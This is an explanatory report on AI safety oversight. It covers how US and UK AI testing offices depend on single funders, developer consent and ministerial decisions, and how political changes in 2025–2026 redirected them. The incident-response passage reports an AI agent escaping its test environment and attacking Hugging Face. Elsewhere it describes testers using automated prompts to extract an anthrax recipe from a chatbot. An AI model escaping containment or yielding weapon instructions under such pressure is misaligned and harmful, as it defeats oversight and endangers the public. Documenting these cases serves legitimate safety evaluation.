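# AI safety oversight that depends on one institution: political change, funding and backup arrangements

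## What AI oversight bodies do and how oversight comes to depend on one

AI oversight bodies examine advanced AI models for dangerous abilities and report their findings to governments, developers or the public. Two small government offices do much of the public side of this work: the US Commerce Department's testing center (the US center), which has had three names since 2023, and Britain's AI Security Institute (the UK institute). Independent evaluators outside government test models or review developers' safety practices, often with money and access that others can withdraw.

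Concentration means that an oversight function depends on a single body, funder or source of access and would stop without it. A new administration, a reorganisation, a late budget or a funder's doubts can cause such a loss by weakening an office, even if it stays open.

### Two small offices

In November 2023 the U.S. Department of Commerce announced an AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement and standards agency (*At the Direction of President Biden*, 2023). It was set up to support duties that President Biden had just given the department by executive order. The office became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025 and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in 2026. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI. The office is still part of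 NIST. Its duties include making voluntary agreements with developers and running unclassified evaluations of their models, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page.

Rishi Sunak, then British prime minister, announced the UK institute the same month at a summit at Bletchley Park. It began in the science department and moved to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of British government, under the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* of July 2026. It is the larger of the two, with roughly 100 staff and £360 million in public funding, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

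No statute created either office, and neither can block a model's release. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) stated that the institute "is not a regulator" and would not be responsible for release decisions. Ministers created it by their own decision, as Tony Rost (2026) notes in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, and it cannot compel a developer to disclose anything or change a model. Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role in advancing AI* (2025) described the American office as existing "on a temporary basis" and urged Congress to make it permanent. Congress had still not done so in July 2026, when Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* noted that nobody in the federal government or at the leading AI companies was legally obliged to listen to the office.

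### Legal and budget terms

A statutory body is a public body that the legislature created by law, so the executive alone cannot lawfully abolish it. Codification means writing an existing body and its duties into statute. An executive order is much weaker because it is a president's instruction to federal agencies, which a successor can cancel. Trump revoked Biden's AI order in January 2025, at the start of his second term, but the center that was supposed to support the order remained.

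Preemption is the displacement of US state law by federal law. It often becomes entangled with codification because the same bills tend to include both. The draft Great American AI Act would have given the center far more money, but Transformer reports that its preemption clause was too broad for most Democrats and left the bill almost no chance of passing in the current Congress.

Congress provides money in two steps. An authorization is a law that permits a programme and suggests its funding, and an appropriation is a separate law that supplies the money. The two amounts can differ widely. A bill that the House Science Committee approved in June 2026 would authorize $20 million a year for the center in fiscal years 2027 through 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), while Congress appropriated up to $10 million for fiscal 2026.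 If that bill became law, the center would still need an appropriation to receive the larger sum. When Congress has not agreed a full budget by the start of the fiscal year on 1 October, it can pass a continuing resolution, a temporary law that keeps agencies funded, usually at the previous year's level.

### Six functions and what they need

Pre-deployment testing is the examination of a model for dangerous capabilities or behaviour before its public release. It requires access to the model, which developers in the US and the UK provide through voluntary agreements, with no legal obligation to do so. CAISI, as the US center was then called, stated in May 2026 that developers frequently supply models with safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can measure the underlying ability and not just the refusals. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased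 models. But developers decide how much access to give, and the UK institute's researchers receive no information about how companies train the leading models.

The work also requires specialists who are hard to recruit. The New York Times describes four specialists in London trying to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. It refused their plain requests, so they used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts until it produced a recipe. The institute pays staff below its senior leaders at most £145,000 a year, and many of its staff gave up multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies. Some tests also require very sensitive knowledge, which is why the institute's founding paper argued that only governments can run evaluations bearing on national security. The American agreements therefore allow testing in classified environments, with experts from other agencies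 taking part.

Standards work, which means developing agreed methods for measuring and testing AI, depends less on access to unreleased models than on the ability to bring people together. By February 2024 the US center had a consortium of more than 280 organisations. A law of January 2021 also directs NIST, the center's parent agency, to support AI standards and develop a risk framework. If the center closed, NIST would still have that duty, but somebody would have to renegotiate the agreements for testing unreleased models.

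Publishing the findings costs little once the tests are done, but it requires permission from the parent department and sometimes, in practice, from the developer. The findings may also be published only after a model's release. The US center published its evaluation of OpenAI's o1 model on 18 December 2024, thirteen days after the full version went on sale, although it may have done the testing before the release.

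Advising government works only if people in power are willing to listen. The UK institute has had unusually good access to them, whether through luck or effort. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also the prime minister's AI adviser, and its interim director, Adam Beaumont, came from GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. Funding can't secure this kind of access, and a single resignation or election could end it.

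Incident response begins when someone reports the incident. In the summer of 2026 an OpenAI agent (an AI system that carries out tasks on its own) escaped its test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* reports that companies then disclosed a series of other breakouts, often weeks or months afterward and in some cases only because independent researchers had found them. Responders therefore need companies to be either legally required to report incidents or given enough legal protection to report them willingly. In November 2026 the Trump administration was still working on national reporting standards, and a 2015 law that shields companies when they share information about cyber threats was due to expire the next month.

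Enforcement needs legal authority, and neither office has any. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that Congress had enacted no law establishing broad powers to regulate AI. *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a study of British AI policy, recounts that Britain set up an institute to monitor risks but, unlike the European Union, refrained from regulating the development of the most advanced models. A government can still act through older powers. In 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to cut off access to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. The US center had apparently tested one of the models days earlier, with little visible effect on the decision.

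### When two bodies count as one

Oversight can depend on a single source of legal authority, money, staff, classified knowledge or developer consent, so counting organisations is a poor way to measure concentration. A better test is to ask, for each oversight function, which single source could stop it by withdrawing.

Developers' consent is the clearest example of a shared dependency. The US center and the UK institute have different governments, budgets and staff, but both get unreleased models from the same few companies, by agreement. If one of those companies stopped sharing, both governments could lose access to its next model at the same time. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one event disables several supposedly separate safeguards. This risk removes much of the added safety of having two bodies. A developer can also choose which governments get access. Anthropic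 gave Mythos to only one government organisation outside the United States, the UK institute, so every other government had a single foreign source of independent test results for that model, even if it had its own institute.

Oversight bodies can also depend on whoever funds them. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed at a White House meeting in December 2026 to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by the end of the month. That could add several new auditors, but each would depend on the company it examines for its fee and its access. Companies can limit what outside evaluators see or do without them altogether, as the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* (2026) points out. Such an auditor still adds skill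 and a second review, but does little when the company would rather not be checked.

Other organisations can also depend on an oversight body for funding. The AI Security Institute announced in February 2026 that its Alignment Project, a research fund with several partners, was supporting 60 projects, with total funding of £27 million. If the UK government cut the institute's budget, research groups with no formal part in government oversight could lose funding too.

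### Five ways to lose oversight

Everyone would notice if either office were abolished, and neither had been by December 2026. The UK institute even survived the break-up of the department that housed it.

Loss of staff or money is slower, and it can happen to bodies with far stronger legal protection. Rost cites workforce reductions of about 15 per cent at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which raise doubts about its capacity to review AI medical devices as their number grows. In an office of a few dozen people, a handful of departures may end a whole line of testing.

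A change of mandate keeps an institution's staff and budget but redirects them to other work. For the subjects it drops, the effect is close to abolishing the institution. The UK institute's founding paper listed bias, discrimination and effects on democracy among its early testing priorities, but bias and discrimination were no longer in its scope by the time it became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The American institute's renaming that June came with a similar shift towards national security and what the U.S. Department of Commerce called enhancing innovation. Whether such a change is a loss depends on which risks one worries about. Someone concerned mainly with bioweapons might count the narrower focus as a gain.

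An oversight body's loss of influence is harder to see because its work continues. Transformer, whose main funder is the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, argued that the US center had simply been "sidelined" and was not under threat. In its account, the center kept testing models while others decided what to do about them.

An oversight body can also keep working, and perhaps even advising, but stop telling the public what it finds. The Associated Press reported in November 2026 that the US center had stopped publishing its research. The center's page lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model released on 16 June, so the stop was either not total or not immediate. Anyone can download an open-weight model, so testing one doesn't require the developer's consent. The UK institute publishes a good deal but shares much of its research only with certain agencies and companies.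 Some secrecy is sensible, such as withholding instructions for making anthrax, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether a silent body is being prudent, has had a report suppressed, or has stopped doing the work.

Reducing one of these losses can make another worse. In October 2026 the administration planned to move three senior officials from the US center to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. Supporters of closer ties expected the center to gain prominence and perhaps more funding. Critics feared that officials would alter or mute its findings. Both could be right, since the center could gain influence while publishing less.

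### Rost's resilience ratings

Rost defines institutional resilience as requiring that governance arrangements "degrade gracefully under stress instead of failing catastrophically". That means redundancy (more than one body able to perform the same function), diversity among institutions, and resistance to single points of failure. He rates six arrangements as strong, adequate, strained or failing, and none is rated strong for resilience.

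| Arrangement | Resilience | Main grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Sentencing algorithms in US state courts | Adequate | Several tools in use; each jurisdiction decides for itself |
| FDA regulation of AI medical devices | Strained | Staff cuts; weak monitoring after approval |
| EU AI Act | Adequate (borderline) | Many authorities at several levels, most not yet operating |
| International Atomic Energy Agency inspections, as a model for AI | Adequate | Survived North Korea's withdrawal and long non-compliance by Iran |
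| UK institute | Strained | No statute and no replacement, though its open-source testing software would survive |
| AI companies' voluntary commitments | Failing | No outside mechanism steps in if a company's own safety governance fails |

Rost says these ratings are one analyst's judgments and asks for independent raters to repeat the exercise. He concedes that a sceptic could mark the EU AI Act down to "strained", because redundancy that has never been tested under stress proves little. The UK's "strained" rating also looks open to dispute. His criteria for that grade assume some structural redundancy, while "failing" covers single points of failure with no redundancy and demonstrated fragility. He also writes that nothing replaces the UK institute if it fails or loses political support, which is closer to "failing". The case for "strained" rests mostly on the Inspect software, which other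 testers can go on using but which gives them no authority to act on the results.

The comparison between the FDA and the sentencing tools may be the more useful part. The FDA has statutory powers and more than a century of regulatory experience, but it ranks below a patchwork of state courts with no central regulator. This is because one round of staff cuts can weaken national review, while no single failure can disable every state's arrangements. The patchwork also has drawbacks, since no body monitors the sentencing tools across states and the states do not share performance data.

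## How a new US administration redirected the federal testing center

Between January 2025 and December 2026, the Trump administration changed the US center's name, mission, leadership, publications and reporting line without needing a vote in Congress. The center stayed open and kept testing models throughout. The table shows how the administration made each change and what kind of evidence supports it, because several of the most important claims come only from anonymous sources.

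| Date | What happened | Lever | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Commerce creates the AI Safety Institute | Presidential direction and a departmental decision | Official announcement |
| January 2025 | Trump revokes Biden's AI order | Executive order | Published text |
| February 2025 | Press reports say NIST will dismiss up to 500 people | Weak job protection for new employees | Reports of a plan |
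| June 2025 | Commerce renames the office CAISI | Announcement by the commerce secretary | Official announcement |
| April 2026 | Collin Burns loses the director's post after four days | Control of appointments | Wide reporting; reasons come from unnamed officials |
| May 2026 | A web page on developer agreements disappears | Control of the website | Visible removal; unnamed people say who ordered it |
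| June 2026 | A new order puts the National Security Agency in charge of deciding which models need review | Executive order | Published text |
| June 2026 | The center stops publishing most assessments | Instruction from White House officials | Unnamed people; the White House did not deny it |
| July 2026 | Chris Fall resigns and NIST's director becomes acting head | Temporary appointment | Commerce spokesperson |
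| September 2026 | "Super intelligence" replaces "artificial intelligence" | Executive order | Official statement |
| October–November 2026 | Center officials start to answer to the White House | Informal reporting line | Unnamed current and former officials |

### From Biden's order to the first renaming

The executive branch alone created the center. Meyer (2025) pointed out in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency* that when Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, he removed the presidential instruction behind much of the center's work but did not abolish the center. Closing it would have required a further decision, which neither Trump nor the department made.

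The center also kept its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, which gave it access to their major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the testing and did not include all the leading companies. Because the center had no duty to publish, the administration could silence it in June 2026 without breaking any commitment.

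Elizabeth Kelly, the center's first director, announced her departure in early February 2025. NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, had left at the start of the year, so neither the center nor its parent agency had a permanent head when the staff cuts began. On 19 February, Axios and Bloomberg reported that the administration was about to dismiss as many as 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees. The cuts targeted employees on probation, which in US agencies usually covers the first year in a job.

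Dismissing probationary employees would have removed about 15 per cent of NIST's staff. The center would have lost a much larger share, because it was little more than a year old and most of its people were still on probation. A rule about new employees can therefore almost empty a new office even if nobody is targeting it. Meyer wrote that the cuts might prove fatal.

They did not, but it is unclear how many of the center's own staff left. Meyer was describing a plan, and the Commerce Department had not replied to his questions when the article appeared. In November 2026 AP wrote that the center "has experienced departures", but gave no number or dates. The best evidence of its later size is Transformer's July 2026 report that the UK institute had more than three times as many staff. If the UK institute had about 100 people, the center had roughly 30, but without a reliable figure for early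 2025, this can't show how many it lost.

In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the office CAISI. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* quotes his promise that "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards," though the office had never had the power to limit anyone. The center stayed inside NIST and continued much of its work, including testing, guidance and voluntary agreements with developers.

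In March 2024 Kelly described an institute that would work on reducing the risks of AI models and on watermarks to help people tell synthetic content from real content. The center's new mission concentrated on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also included representing the United States against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. The center can test American models for danger while arguing abroad for lighter rules on them, but a foreign government has some reason to wonder whether the advocacy affects how the center reports its test results.

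### Three leaders in four months

Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, headed the center for four days in April 2026. MeriTalk, citing the Washington Post, reported that officials removed him after the White House realised that he had worked for Anthropic. A June Wall Street Journal story, carried by Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, reported that the White House abruptly asked him to resign and that some officials attributed the request to its feud with Anthropic. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, described the episode more mildly as a change of plan. A correction to her article withdrew an earlier statement that Burns would leave the center, so it isn't certain that he left altogether.

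Unnamed officials gave all of the reasons, but they agree on the Anthropic connection. If they are right, the episode may have made the job harder to fill. Many people who can test the most advanced models learned how at the companies that build them, and candidates could now see that a former employer's dispute with the White House might end their appointment within a week.

Chris Fall took over later that month. He had been an Energy Department official in Trump's first term and, more recently, an adviser to the deputy commerce secretary. He resigned in July, after three months, and the Commerce Department confirmed his departure without giving a reason. Arvind Raman, NIST's director and a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, became acting head.

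A Commerce official said everyone had understood from the start that Fall's appointment was temporary, according to *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026). If so, his exit was less of a crisis than it looked. But officials also expected to name a permanent director within weeks, and AP reported in November that there still wasn't one. Raman was running the testing center while also running a standards agency of thousands of people. An acting head with another full-time job has less time to defend a small office in disputes between agencies, although there is no public evidence that Raman failed to do so.

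### The June 2026 testing order

On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up the current system of federal testing, after shelving a very similar draft in late May. The White House had invited technology executives to watch him sign that draft, then cancelled the event. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) attributes the cancellation to an overnight pressure campaign by prominent technology figures, including Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar. Trump said he did not want a "blocker" in the way of the US lead over China.

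The full order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), does not mention the center. It gives the lead to the Treasury; the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency; and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian networks. They must consult several other officials, including the commerce secretary acting through the director of NIST, the center's parent agency. The order therefore involves the center only indirectly, through NIST's director.

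The agencies first build a classified set of tests for advanced cyber capabilities and choose a threshold. The NSA's director then decides which models pass the threshold and count as "covered frontier models". The director consults the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology adviser, the head of CISA and, as appropriate, defence officials on that decision, but the list includes nobody from Commerce or NIST.

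A developer can then choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners". The government helps choose these partners, who get the model early to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure. The order states that none of this authorises a compulsory licence or permit for new models.

The order's threshold concerns only cyber capabilities, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but very good at helping someone produce a pathogen would not meet it. The center's NIST page lists biosecurity and chemical weapons among its duties, along with cybersecurity, so the order did not reassign a large part of the center's work.

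On 5 June, Trump also issued a national security memorandum on AI. The Congressional Research Service says it directs the defence and energy secretaries, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA to work with industry on the security of data centers and advanced AI, possibly through joint testing. The Wall Street Journal story reported that the memorandum's section on AI threats mentions security officials but not the center. It also reported that some officials were annoyed because they thought the order had assigned a new group work that the center was already doing.

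There is a good argument for involving the NSA, which has far more money and cyber expertise than an office of a few dozen people and can work with secrets that a civilian office can't handle easily. But the order also gives one official a great deal of authority. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, so no outsider with the relevant expertise can catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as independent assessors and that NIST publish the criteria for trusted partners. This would slow the process, as the proposal acknowledges, but those research centers already have secure facilities and don't depend on AI developers for money.

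The center may still get more work than the order's text suggests. The Congressional Research Service noted in July that the order did not make clear which organisations should carry out technical work such as building the benchmarks. The agencies in charge could ask the center's staff to do much of it, but the order does not require them to.

### The unpublished framework

The agencies had until 1 August to design the voluntary framework under which developers submit their models. A White House official told Axios that they had met the deadline, but the White House would not say what the framework contained or when companies would start using it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) points out that the order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework. The White House therefore chose to keep the framework private. The official said that unclassified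 material doesn't have to be broadcast to everyone.

Most public information about the framework comes from unnamed people who heard about the White House's meetings with industry. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, although it defines neither term clearly. "National security risks" could extend beyond the cyber capabilities in the order to biological and chemical dangers. Models under review would be kept in high-security environments with detailed logs of who used them. Officials also encouraged companies to submit models close to their final form.

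Officials from various parts of the administration reportedly carry out the review, and no single office, including the center, is in charge. The framework also reportedly excludes open models, so it does not cover the center's assessments of Chinese open-weight models.

No public document specifies the center's duties under the framework. In July, Transformer relayed reports that the center would have a "crucial" role. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reported only that it "plays a role". It seems most likely that the center does technical tests and others make the decisions, which would fit both descriptions, but this is a guess.

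Semafor reported industry fears that companies left out of the briefings might not volunteer for reviews they knew little about. The framework's secrecy also makes it hard to hold anyone responsible. If a dangerous model got through, outsiders could not tell whether the center had missed something, given a warning that others ignored, or never seen the model. On 7 August the nonprofit Protect Democracy asked the Commerce Department for the framework's full text under the Freedom of Information Act, in *Combined FOIA Requests* (2026), and requested a reply within 20 business days. The White House had still not released the text on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

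### How the center went quiet

In May 2026, a section of the Commerce Department's website about the center's testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft disappeared, the first sign of tighter control over the center's public work. Transformer reported that the department gave no explanation. People familiar with the matter told the Journal that the instruction to remove the section came from White House officials, who were then preparing the executive order.

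The agreements seem to have remained in place after the page was removed. After Fall resigned in July, Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* (2026) still listed all three companies, along with OpenAI and Anthropic, among the developers the center works with. The removal may have been little more than an attempt to stop the center from getting ahead of the president's announcement. Even so, it showed that the White House could remove public information about the center without closing it or changing anything else.

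According to unnamed people cited by the Journal, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials told the center in June to stop publishing its model assessments while the administration put the new order into effect. In the reply the newspaper quoted, White House spokeswoman Liz Huston praised Cairncross and said the whole administration was working closely together, but she did not dispute the halt.

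The instruction sounded temporary, and the framework was complete by early August, but according to AP the halt was still in place in November. Either the administration considers the order still not fully in effect, or the restriction has outlasted its original reason. No official has publicly said which is the case.

Ted Budd, a Republican senator, protested early. His *CAISI Letter* (2026), dated 26 June, asked Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, to allow publication "to the extent possible". Budd supported the NSA's new role and thought the agency could work with the center. He argued that published findings help outside researchers, and that the center's work on DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had helped American businesses avoid insecure models.

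This argument may explain the known exception to the halt, the center's assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released a week after the Journal's story. An unflattering report on a Chinese model suits an administration that wants to win a race with China, and it reveals no American company's secrets. One report is too little to prove a policy. If there is one, the public can learn from the center about the weaknesses of Chinese models but not about those of the American models that most Americans use.

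### A second renaming and a new reporting line

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" across the executive branch. The Commerce Department says on its *Super Intelligence* page that the new term better captures the technology's promise. The next day, NIST updated its general AI page, which dates from 2017 and is now titled *Super intelligence*.

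For the center, this was mostly a change in wording. Its current duties closely match those Nextgov reported after the first renaming: voluntary agreements, the same three areas of risk, coordination with other agencies and resistance to foreign regulation. The 2025 renaming was much more significant because it came with a new mission.

The changes in reporting lines were more important. On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal AI policy, which would report directly to him and his chief of staff. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* (2026) names its four leaders, none of whom comes from the Commerce Department: Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor,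 who runs the federal personnel office.

About a week later The Information, a technology news site, reported that three senior center officials would move to the White House and report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official told the site that the center's leaders needed to be closer to decisions because of coordination problems with Commerce. Reuters repeated the report but could not immediately reach the White House or the Commerce Department. According to a senior Commerce official cited in the report, Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the center six months earlier, which would have been around April.

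In November AP also reported that officials at the center had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former government officials who knew about the conversations, and the White House did not answer AP's specific questions. The two accounts may describe the same arrangement. Because they come from different newsrooms and partly different kinds of source, it is fairly likely that the reporting line has changed. It is unclear how much, since the center still formally belongs to NIST.

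Officials can easily start an informal arrangement, but it is hard for anyone else to examine because there is no order to read and perhaps no written record of which findings went to the White House first. This administration began the arrangement quietly, and a future one could end it the same way.

### What survived

The center kept testing models. Two people familiar with its work told Transformer in July that its tests and research were continuing as before, and the Journal's sources said it was still evaluating models and coordinating with other agencies. These accounts are anonymous, like those of the halt on publication, but the public GLM-5.2 assessment supports them.

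The center also kept some of its expertise. Transformer reported that it was widely thought to have some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. Its head of AI safety was Paul Christiano, who once led model alignment work at OpenAI. Despite what happened to Burns, the center can evidently still employ people from the AI companies.

The center could examine more companies' models in 2026 than in 2024, but the public heard less about what it found. The Biden-era testing agreements were with OpenAI and Anthropic, and by the summer of 2026 the center was also working with Google, Microsoft and xAI. xAI's participation is a gain because, according to Meyer, Musk's companies had not joined the other big developers that signed up to help the institute in its early days.

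In February 2025 the center and Scale AI, a company that builds tools for testing AI, announced a joint research agreement. The agreement outlasted the staff cuts, both renamings and the changes of director. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes the result, DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions released in October.

DualChem's questions are deliberately ambiguous. The same chemical process may help make a useful material or a harmful one, and the test measures how much a model would help a beginner who asked about it. Scale tested roughly 30 advanced models, which answered about half of the questions correctly, and the best reached roughly 67 per cent. Models that identified a question as potentially dangerous usually answered it anyway, and they were no more likely to refuse when the risk was high and the benefit low. Scale keeps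 the questions private so that developers can't train models on them.

The government chose chemistry as the subject, according to Scale, so the center could still steer research on a danger that the June order doesn't mention. But Scale, rather than the center, published the findings. Outside partners may be able to publish what the center doesn't, if they want to and the government lets them. Scale also has a commercial interest, since its policy chief told FedScoop that it could build more such tests in any field the government cares about.

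### Sidelined or closer to power?

Transformer's case that the administration sidelined the center rests mainly on the center's small part in government decisions. The center had only a peripheral role in the discussions that led to export restrictions on two Anthropic models, and in those where the administration delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Politico named seven officials involved in the White House's first response to Anthropic's Mythos, and none worked at the center. Fall held technical meetings with the company and administration officials the following Monday.

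Transformer also compared the two companies' published safety documents. Those for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by the UK institute and none found by the center. The center could have reported its findings privately or tested for something else, so the comparison is limited evidence of how much it found. It does show that the center was getting little public credit for whatever it found in that summer's most important models.

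The argument for closer ties to the White House starts from almost the same facts. Even an independent technical office is not much use if nobody consults it. If the center's results arrived too late or at too low a level to affect decisions, moving its leaders closer to decision-makers could help. The UK institute has benefited from that kind of access.

The administration seems to have already tried involving the White House in running the center. If Lutnick did invite Kratsios and Cairncross to help run it in about April, they were involved when the web page was removed and publication was halted, and Cairncross reportedly took part in ordering the halt. The June order, which gave the key decision to the NSA, came in the same period. White House control of the center clearly increased. The center's influence may also have increased in classified discussions, but there was no public sign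 of it. The extra money that supporters hoped for had not arrived by November, when AP still put the center's allocation at $10 million a year.

Influence may also go to the three senior officials who move rather than to the center. They make up a large share of the leadership of such a small organisation. They could become important White House advisers, while the center would lose the managers who protected its research and dealt with developers.

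In June, OpenAI called for the center to have more resources and responsibilities. The company has also talked to administration officials about preserving the center's power, according to the Journal. Its support is useful, but it has a stake in the outcome, because developers have reason to prefer a familiar civilian tester to security agencies that might delay a release. Sacks and other White House advisers also worried about delays, but they were wary of overzealous testing by any agency.

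The evidence so far fits Transformer's view better. The administration reduced the center's role in decisions and made its work less public, although it did not cut the center off from the models. A formal role in the framework, a permanent director or a return to regular publication would be good evidence that closeness to the White House had started to help.

The White House's plans for checking AI companies leave the center's role unclear. In October Kupor said that the government was not "just going to sit around and wait" for companies to report on themselves, and he suggested private auditors whose work officials could verify, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. The center would be an obvious candidate to verify that work. But the commitments that followed the Super Intelligence Force's December meeting with the companies concerned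 the companies' own internal teams, outside auditors and an independent committee. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), a Czech news report, says that the committee should meet by 31 January 2027 to judge whether companies are keeping to their voluntary accord. None of the commitments it describes gives the center a task.

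## How a change of prime minister moved the UK institute

Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 and on his first day broke up the department that housed the UK institute. He could legally have closed the institute, but it moved to the Cabinet Office and continued its work. By late November, Burnham was citing its warnings to MPs.

### How a prime minister can break up a department

A British prime minister decides which departments exist and what each one does. Most acts of Parliament give powers to "the Secretary of State", which in law is a single office shared by every minister with that title. After a reorganisation, a different secretary of state can therefore simply start using the powers. Where a power belongs to one named minister, the Ministers of the Crown Act 1975 lets the government transfer it by order. MPs and peers can question the change, but it doesn't require a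 bill.

The announcement can be very short. In June 2025, Burnham's predecessor, Keir Starmer, told MPs in *Machinery of Government* (2025) that responsibility for the government's own cyber-security was moving immediately from the Cabinet Office to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (the science department).

The institute had no legal protection from such a decision because it was never a separate body in law. It grew out of a 2023 meeting in Downing Street. Rishi Sunak told The New York Times that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind warned him at the meeting that AI's abilities were accelerating. His government then set up the institute as part of the science department. When a prime minister moves a department's responsibilities, the teams that carry them out move with them.

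Ofcom, the communications regulator, is in a stronger position than the institute. *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (Ball, 2026) explains that the same reorganisation changed which ministers oversee Ofcom. But Parliament gave Ofcom its powers to enforce the Online Safety Act, and Burnham would have needed a new act to take them away, whereas he could have used a written statement to close the institute or merge it into another team.

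### The 2025 change of name and scope

Ministers had already changed the institute's work without legislation. Peter Kyle, then science secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025 that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. Ten days later Kyle (2025) explained the decision in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee. He wrote that the institute would "not focus on issues such as bias or freedom of speech", which his department was addressing through other programmes.

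Kyle also set up a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office (the UK's interior ministry) and told the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country, open or closed. He kept one older concern in its scope, that danger could come from the models themselves and not only from people misusing them.

In a written statement the same day, *AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025) said the new name better reflected priorities the staff had always had. That was only partly right, because early plans had included testing for bias and discrimination. The institute lost part of its scope, but less than the new name might suggest, because it continued to research whether people can keep control of AI.

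The government showed no hurry to give the institute a legal footing. In July 2025 the junior minister Feryal Clark was asked in a parliamentary question whether the government planned to grant the institute statutory powers. Clark (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, replied, without mentioning the institute, that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use.

### Burnham's reorganisation

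In July 2026 Burnham, a former mayor of Greater Manchester, replaced Starmer as prime minister without a general election, and Labour stayed in government. The institute therefore faced a milder test than the US center did in 2025, when the other party took over.

Shortly before Burnham took office, Manthorpe reported in *Andy Burnham's AI Question* that he and his team did not see AI as a priority in itself. The plan to break up the science department may not have been his. *'Phenomenal waste of time'* (Koopman, 2026) cites people familiar with the discussions who said it originated in the Cabinet Office. Starmer had moved several digital teams out of the Cabinet Office in 2024, and Ben Johnson, a former adviser at the science department, said that civil servants at the centre had "always been a bit annoyed about that". That annoyance can't be the whole explanation, because the largest of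 those teams, the Government Digital Service, went to the culture department and not back to the Cabinet Office.

The government split the science department's work three ways. Science and research funding went to the business department, and digital services went to the culture department. The institute moved to the Cabinet Office, along with AI strategy and the use of AI in the public sector. Burnham also created an AI Taskforce at the centre of government and let the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, attend cabinet, though not as a full member.

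In its fact sheet, the UK government argued that technology was the foundation of all future industry, culture and public services rather than a separate sector, so work on technology belonged in other departments. It wanted AI strategy close to the prime minister to promote growth and speed up the civil service's use of AI. Those are reasons for centralising AI policy in general. The fact sheet mentions the institute only in the list of responsibilities to be moved and makes no argument about testing models.

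### Objections and costs

The Institute for Government, a think tank that studies how British government works, objected at once. In *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, its researcher Dunlop called the change "a mistake" because the science department had only just recovered from the disruption of being set up. The department could also consider AI together with other technologies and the government's digital strategy. Narayan now had responsibilities in two departments, neither of which ran the Government Digital Service.

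Matt Clifford, Starmer's AI adviser, objected before the decision was official. IT Pro's *UK tech trade associations hit out amidst reports DSIT could be scrapped* quotes his post calling it "a big mistake" that would tie up the most senior science and technology officials when they had urgent work to do.

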